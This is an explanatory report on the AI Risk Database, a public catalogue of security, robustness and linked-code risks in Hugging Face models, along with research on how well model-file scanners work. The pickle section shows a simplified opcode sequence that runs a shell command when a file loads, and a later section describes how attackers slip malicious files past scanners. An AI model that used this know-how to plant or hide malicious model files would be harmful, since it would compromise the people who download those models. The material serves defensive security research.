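# The AI Risk Database: a public catalogue of risks in openly shared machine learning models

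## What the AI Risk Database is and why it was built

The AI Risk Database is a free, searchable catalogue of security, fairness and reliability problems in publicly downloadable machine learning models. Robust Intelligence, a company that sold testing software for AI systems, launched it on 29 March 2023. In August 2023, the company and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, released an enhanced version as open-source code. The catalogue is now hosted on MITRE's website. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. The database is separate from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,700 general kinds of risk and has a part also called the AI Risk Database, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* shows.

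MITRE describes the database on its home page, *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, as a tool for discovering and reporting risks, meant for organisations that rely on AI. Each entry covers one published model. For example, a developer considering a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative can search for its name and see what a scan of its files found, how it scored in tests, and whether anyone has reported a specific problem with it. Developers can also search for an exact version of a model, which matters because an uploader can replace the files without changing the name.

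### Model hubs and the AI supply chain

A model hub is a website where people publish trained models for others to download, much as programmers share code libraries. Hugging Face is by far the largest. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the main hubs and found that Hugging Face held more than 60,000 models at the time, fifty times as many as the next largest.

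A user who downloads a model from a hub gets a folder of files. Most of the folder is taken up by the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does with an input. A configuration file records the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, so that the software can put each weight in its place. The folder often includes a model card, which is a description written by the uploader. Some folders also contain Python code, usually because the model has an unusual design that the standard software can't build by itself.

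People download models because training one from scratch is expensive. Jiang and colleagues interviewed twelve engineers who used Hugging Face, and most of them fine-tuned an existing model, training it a little further on data for their own task. Three said they lacked the computing power to do anything else. "Everyone is reusing models," said Hyrum Anderson, an engineer at Robust Intelligence and co-creator of the database, in Chickowski's *AI Risk Database Tackles AI Supply Chain Risks*, an August 2023 article for the security news site Dark Reading. The outside code, data and trained models that an AI system depends on make up its AI supply chain, and a flaw in any of them can spread to the systems that use it.

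A single shared model can spread widely. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which a security scanner had flagged because loading it could run arbitrary code. The classifier's name appeared in 449 code repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe file format, and 82 public applications on Hugging Face used it. The flag doesn't prove that the file has harmed anyone, but a person who managed to insert malicious code into it would reach many users.

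### Why loading a model can run code

A file of model weights can run code if it is saved in pickle, a Python file format that model builders have long used to store weights and that the popular machine learning library PyTorch relies on to load them.

A pickle file is a short program for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter follows the file's instructions in order, such as making a list or putting that list in a table, until it has rebuilt the saved object. Most of the instructions are harmless, but one fetches any Python function by name, and another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies. The format includes these two because some complicated objects need a function call to rebuild them. An attacker can write a file that fetches `os.system`, the function that passes commands to the operating system, and calls it with any command they choose.

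That command runs while the file is loading, before the model has processed any input, and with all the permissions of the person who loaded it. The weights may then load normally, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes how the attacker's code can steal sensitive data, tamper with it or open a way into other systems. Safer formats store the numbers without instructions, but Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the unsafe formats remained common.

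### What can be wrong with a public model

A malicious pickle file is only one risk of downloading a model, and the database has a separate method for each of three problems.

The file scan inspects a model's files for suspicious contents that could make them harmful or unsafe, such as a call to `os.system`. Its result does not depend on how well the model performs.

A model with clean files can still behave badly. An image classifier may fail on a photograph that someone has mirrored or darkened, or on one that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice. Language models may fail on text with typing errors, or with letters that an attacker has swapped for look-alikes from another alphabet. A model may also work less well for some groups of people than for others. The database covers these problems with a risk score, which is based on the model's results on test inputs and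 rates it relative to the other models tested. People can also add reports of specific failures. One report on the home page concerns a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) that works on the chat model Falcon-40b-instruct.

The remaining problem is in the source code that the builders used to make the model. Researchers at Indiana University supplied the method for finding these flaws, which is to check the GitHub repositories behind published models. Two public lists created by MITRE give security researchers a common vocabulary for such flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns a number to each specific known vulnerability, such as a bug in one version of a library. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) numbers general types of weakness, such as leaving a password in the code.

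The database later became attached to MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques people use to attack AI systems. MITRE draws these from real attacks and from exercises in which testers play the attacker.

These problems are largely independent of one another. A developer who knows that a model's files are clean has learned almost nothing about whether the model can handle typing errors, so it would make little sense to combine the results into a single verdict of "safe".

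### The gap in 2023

Robust Intelligence's launch post, *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), said that a developer might have thousands of models to choose from for a given task, and usually chose by reputation or by the model card, if there was one. But whoever writes a model card is reporting on their own work. In its press release, reproduced in SalesTechStar's *Robust Intelligence Releases the AI Risk Database to Evaluate Supply Chain Risk*, the company added that claims on public hubs about performance and robustness might be unsupported. It offered the database as a check independent of the hubs. MITRE (2023) gave much the same reason when it joined the project, saying that few tools existed for independent testing.

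Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It sold a platform that tested models automatically, and the database's scores came partly from a subset of the same tests. The diagnosis still looks right, because Jiang and colleagues, academics with no such product to sell, had reached a very similar one.

Almost all of the twelve engineers stressed the importance of popularity when choosing a model. One reasoned that a model with lots of downloads would be a good place to start. Ten complained that details were missing from the hubs, and nine said that a model's real performance often differed from what its developers claimed. The researchers then examined a copy of 63,182 models they had taken from the hub in August 2022. Even for the type of task with the best record, only 17% of models had their performance listed in the standard machine-readable form. The ninth most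 downloaded model on the site, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card.

Reputation was also an unreliable guide, because it was hard to be sure who had published a model. Hugging Face let organisations prove their identity, but only 199 of 6,243 had done so. Uploaders could sign their changes cryptographically, but only 132 of the 63,182 repositories contained signed changes. The site also ran a conventional antivirus program, which flagged nothing. This might mean that the models were clean, or that a program built to recognise known viruses was the wrong tool for finding problems in model files.

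The sample was only twelve people, recruited from among the site's most prolific uploaders. If anything, the interviews probably overstate how carefully people check models, as casual users are unlikely to check more carefully than experts do. Missing information and inflated claims bothered these engineers, but only three of the twelve brought up security or privacy risks. The behaviour tests in Robust Intelligence's database therefore met a need that developers already felt, while its file scans addressed a danger that most of them had not raised.

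It is also unclear whether public warnings change what developers do. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models flagged by Insights DB, a later database from the security company Protect AI. Hugging Face displays the database's warnings. About 22% of the flagged models appeared in at least one open-source project, and in the recurring patterns of code around them the researchers found no sign that developers had verified where a model came from or made it safe before use. Perhaps some developers had seen the warning and judged it harmless, or had written their code before it appeared. But the results should lower confidence that publishing risk information is enough. Robust Intelligence assumed that developers lacked a place to look up risks, but many may not check even when they have one.

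### The launch and the aim of a "VirusTotal for AI"

The database opened with more than 170,000 models from Hugging Face and the smaller PyTorch Hub. Robust Intelligence said other hubs would follow. The company intended the database for security staff, for developers, who could look up a model before adopting it, and for researchers, who could report problems they found. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and other users could vote on its quality. The landing page had two leaderboards, one for developers of the popular models with the fewest known risks and one for contributors of the best-rated reports.

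The company's publicity somewhat overstated what the database offered. Its press release said that the database covered "the majority of public model repositories". That could be true of individual models, since Hugging Face hosted so many of them, but the database drew on only two of the six hubs named in the launch post. The company also spoke of test results and risk scores for all 170,000 models. It ran the behaviour tests only where a model's author had named a suitable dataset and the company could find it, so the figure is best read as the number of models listed.

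Anderson said, "We want this to be VirusTotal for AI." VirusTotal is a free online service, owned by Google, where anyone can check a suspicious file with dozens of antivirus programs. Security teams use it as a routine first check. A similar shared record for AI models spares every company the work of examining the same popular download. But VirusTotal's value comes from pooling the judgements of many competing firms, whereas at launch most of the automated results in the AI Risk Database came from Robust Intelligence alone. The company knew this and invited other makers of testing tools to contribute.

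In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results now appear on Hugging Face's own pages, next to those of other scanners, so that users see the warning before downloading. For file scans, this comes closer to Anderson's aim than a separate website could, because users don't have to remember to visit another site, but it does not replace the behaviour tests.

The catalogue grew quickly at first. By 9 August 2023 it listed more than 260,000 models (Robust Intelligence, 2023), about 50% more than a little over four months earlier. The hub grew much faster, passing two million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026) and reaching 3,192,960 by late October 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Models* page. A catalogue of 260,000 models would cover about 8% of that total.

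The percentage may overstate the shortfall, because a fairly short list could serve most users if it held the most popular models. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. But which models are popular keeps changing. Hugging Face estimates that active interest in an open model lasts roughly six weeks on average. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most popular models on the October 2026 page with 7.5 million downloads, dated from that August, three years after Robust Intelligence gave its count of 260,000.

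## How the database scans files and scores models

Robust Intelligence demonstrated the search with a model called `distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english`. DistilBERT is a compact language model, "uncased" means that it ignores capitalization, and SST-2 is the set of labelled sentences from film reviews that the builders used to fine-tune it.

### Finding the model and listing its files

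A developer can look up the model by typing its name, pasting the address of its Hugging Face page or entering a package URL. A package URL is a standard string that identifies a software package and, optionally, one version of it. For this model, it looks like this:

`pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english@da4550f926c3cc88b2a4617ce78db8145801a8f5`

The word before the slash names the hub, and the characters after the @ sign identify one saved version of the folder. Searching with this version string is safest because it changes whenever the uploader replaces a file, so a developer can tell whether an old check still applies.

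The database lists each version's files in a software bill of materials and analyses each one, including the large binary files that hold the weights. It also tracks files that appear in more than one model. If a scan finds something suspicious in a weights file, a developer can see which other models contain that file, even if someone has republished it under another name. Users can also search by file contents, for example to find models whose files refer to the function `os.system`.

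Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so matching weights files won't link a fine-tuned model to its parent, even though it may have inherited the parent's problems.

### How a scanner reads a file without running it

At launch, the file scan covered pickle, PyTorch, NumPy, TensorFlow and YAML files. A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside, and a NumPy file, which normally holds plain numbers, can also contain pickled objects. TensorFlow files describe a computation, which may include steps that read or write files. YAML is a text format for settings, but some Python programs load it in a way that lets the text create arbitrary objects.

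Pickle shows most clearly how a scan works. The interpreter that loads a pickle file keeps a stack, which is a pile of values. Each instruction can take values from the top of the pile and put its result back. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and added a command that lists the files in the current folder. In simplified form, the added instructions are:

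```
GLOBAL   posix system    fetch the function
STRING   'ls -l'         put the command on the stack
TUPLE1                   wrap it up as the function's arguments
REDUCE                   call the function with those arguments
```

A program that loads the file carries out all four steps. A scanner reads the same bytes but only records what each instruction would do, so the command never runs. (On Linux, Python stores `os.system` as `posix.system`, so scanners look for both.) *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different form of the fetch instruction, which is harder to scan. This form takes the function's name from the stack, so the scanner has to track the stack to know which function the file would fetch.

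The simplest scanners then compare the names with a list of dangerous functions. The AI Risk Database probably worked similarly, judging by the items it recorded, such as `os.system` and `eval`, which runs text as Python code.

A match is a warning, because the function's name shows what a file could do but not what it does. The command that Casey and colleagues inserted is harmless, but the file would have fetched the same function for a command that sent the user's passwords to a stranger. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at the function's arguments and what happens to the result.

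### What the scan found in 2023

Robust Intelligence said at launch that it had found dozens of repositories whose files included unsafe or vulnerable functions. The functions included `os.system`, `popen`, which also starts other programs, and `webbrowser.open`, which opens a web page. The scan found `eval` 54 times in YAML files alone. A few files used otherwise harmless functions with known vulnerabilities, such as one for decompressing data.

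Every unsafe case Robust Intelligence had found by then appeared to be benign. The YAML files used `eval` to do arithmetic, and the other files were demonstrations or research, some of it by the company itself. The press release in SalesTechStar mentioned the dozens of repositories and the possibility of arbitrary code execution, but omitted that every case appeared benign.

In *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, an article for the data company Splunk, Fetterman searched a sample of more than 800 files from the database for risky function names and found 39 matches. Fetterman did not take these as signs of malice, and concluded that risky files made up less than 1% of the total. The published numbers don't quite support that figure. If each match came from a different file, the share would be nearly 5%, and it falls below 1% only if all the matches came from about eight files. The search terms also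 included `getattr`, a function that looks up part of an object, which some harmless models need.

Fetterman's article also shows how exposed the hub was. More than 80% of model files in the March 2023 data were pickle or PyTorch files. The situation has since improved. Qin and colleagues found that 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 contained models that rely on pickle, although this figure counts repositories rather than files.

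### The limits of file scanners

Research from 2025 and 2026 found that file scanners miss real attacks and raise many false alarms. The studies did not test the AI Risk Database's own scanner, but the tools they did test have the same basic difficulty, because they have to infer what a file will do with a function from the function's name.

A list of dangerous functions can't be complete, because Python has an enormous number of libraries and many of them offer an indirect way to run a command. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face as a test, and the scanners there did not detect it. The company's own tool, Fickling, instead allows a short list of functions known to be safe and rejects everything else. The company built the list from 3,000 files in the most popular repositories.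 In the company's tests, Fickling caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones.

That result did not hold for less typical models. When Qin and colleagues tested Fickling on models that Hugging Face had not successfully scanned, it flagged more than 99% of the benign ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, did better but still flagged 177 of 706 benign models. These included all 21 files that Hugging Face's scan had labelled unsafe, so the false alarms that Robust Intelligence saw in 2023 are still a problem.

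Attackers can also hide the function's name. Pickle has a table of numeric codes that stand for functions. Qin and colleagues showed that a file can alter this table while it loads, so that a harmless-looking code refers to `os.system`. ModelScan, another widely used scanner, missed every attack of this kind. Other attacks put the pickle file inside an archive that the machine learning library will open but the scanner won't.

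Sometimes the scanner doesn't support a file's format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face marked two malicious files in the Skops format as "Safe", although none of its scanners could read them. Similarly, the absence of a warning in the AI Risk Database means little for a file in a format the database doesn't cover.

One alternative is to load the model in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool that records the requests a model makes to the operating system, such as opening a network connection. They ran it on 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They then ran four existing scanners on those 41:

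| Scanner | Share of the 41 detected |
| --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 29% |
| PickleScan | 56% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 93% |

The comparison favours the new tool because it includes only malicious models that the tool itself found. Ali and Case acknowledge that the tool misses code that stays dormant during the test. The threat, largely hypothetical when the database opened, is now real. One of the 41 models gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. It went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times before the researchers found it.

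### How the risk score works

The risk score measures a model's behaviour, so someone has to run the model on test data. Suitable data for the film-review model is easy to find because the model's name refers to it. Robust Intelligence used some tests from its commercial platform, along with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks on machine learning models. The tests covered security, fairness and what the company called operational risk.

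The security tests use inputs that someone has deliberately designed to make the model fail. Two of the image attacks need no access to the weights, only the ability to send the model pictures and see its answers:

- HopSkipJump starts with an image that the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original picture, while making sure that the model still gets it wrong.
- Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that make the model less confident in the right answer.

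For a text model, the tests add typing errors, swap in look-alike letters and replace words with synonyms. If the film-review model labels "a dull film" as negative, it should do the same for "a tedious film".

The fairness tests compare a model's results across groups of people. The launch post gives little detail about these tests and reports no findings from them. The operational tests cover ordinary mishaps. They compare the model's performance on its training data and on unseen data, and they make small changes to its input that could happen by accident, such as misspelling a common word.

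The score is based on how many tests a model passes compared with the other models tested, which Robust Intelligence called "grading on a curve". Neither the launch post nor the overview accompanying the released code gives an exact formula, so the weight of each kind of test is unclear. The website also shows a broader "Risk Overview" of each model. According to Robust Intelligence's *Terms of Service* (2023), this takes account of user reports as well as performance, security and fairness.

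Grading on a curve has an odd consequence, which some invented numbers make clear. Suppose that a model passes 70 of 100 tests, and that its percentile is the share of the other models that pass fewer. The model itself never changes, but its comparison group does:

| Invented comparison group | Models that pass fewer than 70 tests | Percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models | 8 of 10 | 80th |
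| The same ten, plus ten stronger models | 8 of 20 | 40th |
| The same ten, plus ten weaker models | 18 of 20 | 90th |

The model fails 30 tests in every row. A relative score therefore helps a developer choose among several models, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model is good enough for a hospital. The score can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because a model that ranks high among those of 2023 may rank low among those of 2026.

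### The scores in 2023

The first results were poor. Half of the image classifiers that Robust Intelligence tested failed 38% of the simple changes, such as flipping an image or altering its contrast, and half failed 40% of the adversarial attacks (presumably at least that many in each case). Half of the language models failed 14% of the adversarial text changes. An image classifier in the middle of the ranking would thus have had a respectable percentile despite failing more than a third of the simple changes.

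The results for simple changes are more informative than the adversarial results, because real photographs vary in contrast and focus. The adversarial results are hard to interpret because the post does not state how far the attacks could alter an image. The figures for text and images are not evidence that language models were more robust, because the tests for the two kinds of model differed.

Robust Intelligence also pointed out that some popular models ranked low. Three image classifiers with more than 250,000 downloads were in the 36th percentile or below for overall risk, and three language classifiers with more than 75,000 downloads were in the 38th percentile or below for security. A high download count therefore doesn't guarantee a high ranking, but the company did not say how many popular models it tested, so these examples can't establish that popularity is a bad guide to quality.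 If popularity had nothing to do with quality, roughly a third of popular models would rank that low.

### How many models had a score

Most of the 170,000 models listed at launch probably had no risk score, because the company tested a model's behaviour only where it could find a dataset that the model's author had named. Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues collected details of 373,634 Hugging Face models between February 2023 and January 2024 for *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, and only 18,913 of those models, about 5%, named a training dataset. If the same share held for the database at launch, about 8,600 of its models could have had a score.

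This rough estimate could be too low. Robust Intelligence may have found datasets mentioned in the text of model cards, outside the field that Lazarine and colleagues counted, and the mix of models on the hub was changing quickly. The press release also said that the automated tests had found vulnerabilities in "tens of thousands" of models. The file scan had flagged only dozens of repositories for unsafe or vulnerable functions, so most of those vulnerabilities presumably came from the behaviour tests, in which case the company must have tested well over 8,600 models. But the estimate could also be too high, because the company needed the dataset itself and may not have found every one that was named.

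Even 20,000 scored models would be only about 12% of the catalogue. Most entries probably had a list of files and scan results but no risk score, so a developer who looked up an obscure model would likely have learned nothing about its behaviour. Testing at this scale was also difficult. Lazarine and colleagues left behaviour tests out of their study because the leading tools were not suitable for scanning large numbers of models.

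### Risk reports

A risk report can describe a failure that no automated test covers. For example, someone who finds that the film-review model consistently misreads sarcasm can log in with a GitHub account and describe the problem in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. Robust Intelligence asked for enough detail for others to reproduce the problem, and contributors can add links as evidence. According to Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the site collects the contributor's GitHub username, name and email address, and may show who wrote the report.

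The company started the collection with reports that its own platform had generated automatically. The terms of service forbid false reports, but they let the company publish reports without checking them first and make users responsible for judging their accuracy. The main filter is therefore other users' votes. Voting works much better on busy sites, where a bad entry soon attracts criticism, but in 2026 the top report on the home page had only five votes.

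The terms also ban automated copying of the site and any commercial use of its content without written permission, even though the company built the database for businesses.

### What the released code contains

The released code lets an organisation run its own copy of the system. MITRE's *AI Risk Database*, the overview page of the code, lists six folders:

| Folder | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `airdb` | The structure of the database, the scanners for model repositories and other utilities |
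| `server` | The program that answers requests for data |
| `frontend` | The website |
| `scripts` | Tools for managing the database and filling it with models |
| `docker` | Instructions for packaging the website and server so that they run on any machine |
| `lint` | Checks on the style of the code |

To set up a copy, the user creates two files, one with a secret key and one with a database password, then starts everything with a single command. A company could use its own copy to keep private records of the models it relies on.

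Reproducing the risk scores would probably be much harder. The overview mentions scanners for repositories but no behaviour tests, and many of the original tests came from a product that Robust Intelligence sold.

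## How models are traced to flaws in their source code

The file scan and the risk score both examine the model that users download, not the code its builders wrote to train it. Hugging Face usually holds a model's weights but not its training code, which is more often on GitHub, so anyone checking that code for flaws has to find it first.

Indiana University's Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab took on this problem. The work began as an undergraduate project, which the university's *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open Source AI Landscape* describes as a search for vulnerabilities in large GitHub repositories and for the ways they spread. According to the university's Kelley School of Business, Robust Intelligence made a gift to the lab in summer 2023, and the results went into the AI Risk Database. Hyrum Anderson, the database's co-creator, co-wrote the slides for the lab's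 first study. The lab was therefore not independent of the company, but it published enough figures for outsiders to check its conclusions.

### From a model card to a report

The method has five steps:

1. Download the model cards from Hugging Face.
2. Extract any links to GitHub and record which model each link came from.
3. Copy the linked repositories, because the scanners work on local files.
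4. Run static scanners, which look for weaknesses in source code by rule, without running the code.
5. Attach the findings to the model's entry in the database as a risk report called "Vulnerabilities in Linked Code".

The researchers considered three kinds of link between models and source code. A model card can link to a GitHub repository, the README file that introduces a repository can mention a Hugging Face model, and code on GitHub can fetch a model through Hugging Face's programming interface. They counted the first two kinds and left the third for later. The reports in the database rely on links from model cards, which are better evidence of where a model came from because a repository that mentions or fetches a model may only be using it.

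MITRE's *Vulnerabilities in Linked Code* (2024) covers a small image generator called `luciolrv/sd-class-butterflies-32`. The model's card links to the repository for a Hugging Face course on image generation. The scanners flagged three pieces of code there, all low in severity and classified as CWE-676, "Use of Potentially Dangerous Function". According to the report, the weaknesses "may not be explicit in the model itself".

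Readers can easily miss that warning because the report's title is so alarming. The report shows only that a scanner's rule matched something in a repository linked from the model's card. The model may have no flaw, and the repository may not contain the code that trained it.

### What the static scanners look for

The lab used three free scanners. Bandit checks Python code, Flawfinder checks C and C++, and Semgrep handles many languages and has some rules specific to AI. Together they run 277 checks, according to Lazarine and colleagues. The checks cover leaked passwords and other secrets, insecure functions and permissions, weaknesses that allow web attacks, and AI-specific problems.

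A Semgrep rule is a pattern to search for in code. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) introduced 11 rules for machine learning libraries. One of them matches calls like this:

`numpy.load(..., allow_pickle=True)`

NumPy has blocked the loading of pickled objects by default since a 2019 vulnerability report, so a match means that a programmer has turned the dangerous behaviour back on. But the rule doesn't account for where the file comes from. If a training program loads a file that it saved a minute earlier, an attacker has little opportunity to interfere. Bandit's rule for PyTorch, *B614*, has the same limitation. It flags `torch.load`, although the danger arises only when the data is untrusted.

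Some rules have little to do with security. One from Trail of Bits flags code that does not automatically "pin" memory. Pinning keeps data at a fixed place in memory so that a graphics processor can copy it faster. The slides for the lab's first study use the failure to pin memory to explain CWE-676, the second most common type of weakness, but they wrongly describe pinning as a way to keep unauthorised people out of memory. If the same rule produced the three findings for the butterfly model, they concern speed rather than a security flaw.

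### The 2023 and 2025 studies

In *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, Kathikar, Nair and colleagues (2023) collected about 110,000 Hugging Face models and found GitHub links in the cards of 9,562 (9%). They then scanned 29,168 repositories, made up of 111 "root" repositories from Hugging Face's own GitHub account, 28,067 forks of these (copies in other users' accounts) and 990 repositories found by searching for "huggingface". The scanned repositories were not the ones that the cards linked to, and only 18% of them had a README that mentioned a Hugging Face model.

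The scanners returned 5,916,698 findings, of which 4,891,124 were low severity. The most common type that Kathikar and colleagues listed was CWE-502, unsafe loading of data, with 667,977 findings, most of them for the use of pickle.

The lab's 2025 paper, by Lazarine and colleagues, covers 373,634 models and 39,115 repositories. It reports 6,751,739 findings, 83% of them low severity. This time the researchers did scan the repositories linked from model cards, along with code from papers at major AI conferences. The table shows where the findings came from:

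| Source of repositories | Repositories | Findings | Share of findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links in model cards | 6,554 | 510,346 | 7.6% |
| Research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 4.8% |
| Hugging Face's own account | 111 | 1,915 | under 0.1% |
| Forks of Hugging Face's repositories | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 86.4% |
| Keyword search | 990 | 79,899 | 1.2% |

The last three rows are identical to the 2023 results, so the paper added only about 835,000 findings to the earlier total. The first row covers the code behind published models. Those repositories had an average of 78 findings each, five of them high severity.

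The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many models it linked to GitHub. It reports 241,403, or 11% of the collection, but 241,403 would be 65%. The extra 2 is probably a typing error, since 41,403 would be 11%. However, the paper's counts for four groups of linked models add up to 47,406, or about 13%. Whether the share is 11% or 13%, the method gives no information about the source code of most models.

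### Why the totals say little about danger

About 86% of the 2025 findings come from forks, which start as exact copies of other repositories. If a thousand people copy a repository with one flaw, the scanners report a thousand findings for a single mistake. Many of those copies may have no users.

The Kelley School of Business reports on a talk in which Ben Lazarine, a doctoral student there, made the lab's case for counting forks anyway. He said that people who forked a repository often introduced new vulnerabilities or preserved old ones that the original had since fixed. A fork doesn't receive later fixes unless its owner brings them in, so someone who builds on a three-year-old copy may be using code with flaws that were fixed in the original long ago.

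The published figures don't show how often this happens. To measure it, the researchers would need to compare each fork with the original as it was when copied and as it is today. They instead compared current totals. Forks had an average of about 172 low-severity findings each, while root repositories had about one, a difference that copying alone can't explain. The slides suggest that low-severity flaws may have developed and persisted in new repositories, but they don't explain why the gap is so large.

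The original, or root, repositories look unusual. Low-severity findings made up only 7% of their total, compared with 83% in both the forks and the repositories found by keyword search. Perhaps the researchers scanned or filtered the root repositories differently. Fewer than half of them contained source code, which would lower the average, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

Several other figures need care:

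- The slides conclude that most findings in the root repositories were high severity. Their own table shows 36% high and 57% medium.
- They list CWE-502 in 241,207 "distinct repositories" among 28,067 forks, which is impossible. The column may count files.
- The three commonest weakness types account for only about 16% of all findings in the 2023 study. The slides don't give types for the rest, so CWE-502 may not be the commonest problem overall.
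- The 2025 paper gives an average of 12 high-severity findings per fork, but its table works out at about 19.

The underlying code may still be unsafe. Kathikar and colleagues found 516 uses of pickle in `transformers`, Hugging Face's main library for running models, and a flaw there could affect many people. But a finding is not necessarily a vulnerability, and nobody has published a check of what share of the six million findings an attacker could exploit.

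### Whether the link leads to the right code

Model cards link to GitHub for many reasons, and a wrong link makes the rest of the report irrelevant. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) therefore kept a link only if it contained the name of the model or its owner. Of 388,444 models, 32,149 (8.3%) had a link that passed. The researchers then checked by hand the repositories of 50 language models chosen at random from those with such links. They found that 22% had no training code, and one contained only PDF files.

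The butterfly model's link would fail this test, and so would those in four other reports on MITRE's site. MITRE's report on `chh6/a2c-PandaReachDense-v2` lists "802 CWEs", but these are 802 matches of five types, all in stable-baselines3, a widely used library for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The reports on two more models, made by different people, each list 807 findings in the same library. Another model's card links to a toolkit from the game software company Unity, in which the scanners found 935 matches. That report gives the number of high-severity vulnerabilities as 11 in one sentence and 0 in another.

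The stable-baselines3 links probably come from a template. Two other users' Hugging Face model cards, *A2C Agent playing AntBulletEnv-v0* and *A2C Agent playing PandaReachJointsDense-v3*, credit the library in the same words, and both still contain the line "TODO: Add your code". A shared template may be why reinforcement learning models had a higher rate of links in the 2023 study (19%) than other kinds of model (9% to 12%).

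Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is. The 8.3% that passed the stricter test is not far below the Indiana lab's 9% and 11%, so the lab's links may be better overall than these examples suggest, although the two groups counted different sets of models.

The method also misses code that does exist. Ajibode and colleagues took 971 popular language models with no usable link and searched their owners' profiles and papers by hand. They found a repository with training resources for 236 of them, about a quarter.

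Even when a report links to the right repository, the code there may not match the version of the model. The researchers found that developers often update GitHub without updating Hugging Face, or the reverse. MITRE's reports identify the exact version of the model but give only the address of the repository. This might be why two reports from the same day give different totals for stable-baselines3. A developer reading a report can't tell whether a flaw was present when the builders trained the model, or whether they have fixed it since.

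### Who a flaw in training code can harm

If a model's training code loads data unsafely, it puts the people who train the model at risk. Someone who downloads only the weights never runs that code. NVIDIA makes a related argument that CVEs should generally apply to applications and frameworks, because vulnerabilities are in the code around a model and not in its weights.

In some cases, flaws in a model's source code can affect people who use the model. A developer who retrains a model with its original code is exposed to that code's flaws. A password left in a public repository could let an attacker log in to the builder's account and replace the weights with a malicious file, which everyone who then downloads the model would receive. The stable-baselines3 findings could also matter to users, because they need the library to run the model. But the flaw is in the library, so one report on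 the library would be more useful than nearly identical reports on every model trained with it.

Some models also come with Python code, which Hugging Face's software runs on the user's computer if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model hubs. They used Bandit and Semgrep, as the Indiana lab had, plus a third scanner, CodeQL. But they first traced which code could run while a model was loading and ignored the rest, because including unused scripts would greatly overestimate the risk.

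This approach gives people choosing a model information much closer to what they need. The AI Risk Database seems to have had no method designed to check the Python code in a model's own folder. At launch its file scan did not cover Python files, and the Indiana lab looked for code on GitHub.

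## The link to MITRE ATLAS, the Cisco acquisition and the evidence of use

On 9 August 2023, Robust Intelligence announced the Indiana lab's scans and a second partnership, with MITRE. The company and MITRE published an enhanced version of the database's code on GitHub that day. Their long-term plan was to host the database among the tools of MITRE ATLAS, the public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

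The partners scheduled two days of demonstrations that week at Black Hat Arsenal, the Black Hat security conference's showcase for open-source tools. Chickowski named the presenters as Anderson, ATLAS leader Christina Liaghati and Indiana lab director Sagar Samtani.

MITRE carried out the hosting plan, moving the website from airisk.io to its own domain and the code to the ATLAS account on GitHub. In a November 2023 fact sheet, MITRE (2023) listed the database among the open-source tools that the ATLAS team was working on with industry and universities.

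Chickowski reported that MITRE would improve the database's vulnerability research, classification and risk scoring by tying it more closely to ATLAS. This is hard to check because the partnership announcement, the fact sheet and the overview of the code don't link any of the database's tests to a particular ATLAS technique.

MITRE has continued to develop ATLAS. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes work on a searchable graph of ATLAS's contents and on scripts that imitate attacks on companies' chatbots. MITRE's GitHub page for ATLAS now includes an AI agent that uses the graph to answer questions about ATLAS. These projects have little to do with checking downloaded models.

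### Ways of attacking and lists of models

ATLAS describes ways of attacking AI systems, whereas the database lists particular models. A security team can learn from ATLAS that attackers hide code in model files, but has to look elsewhere to find out which files to avoid.

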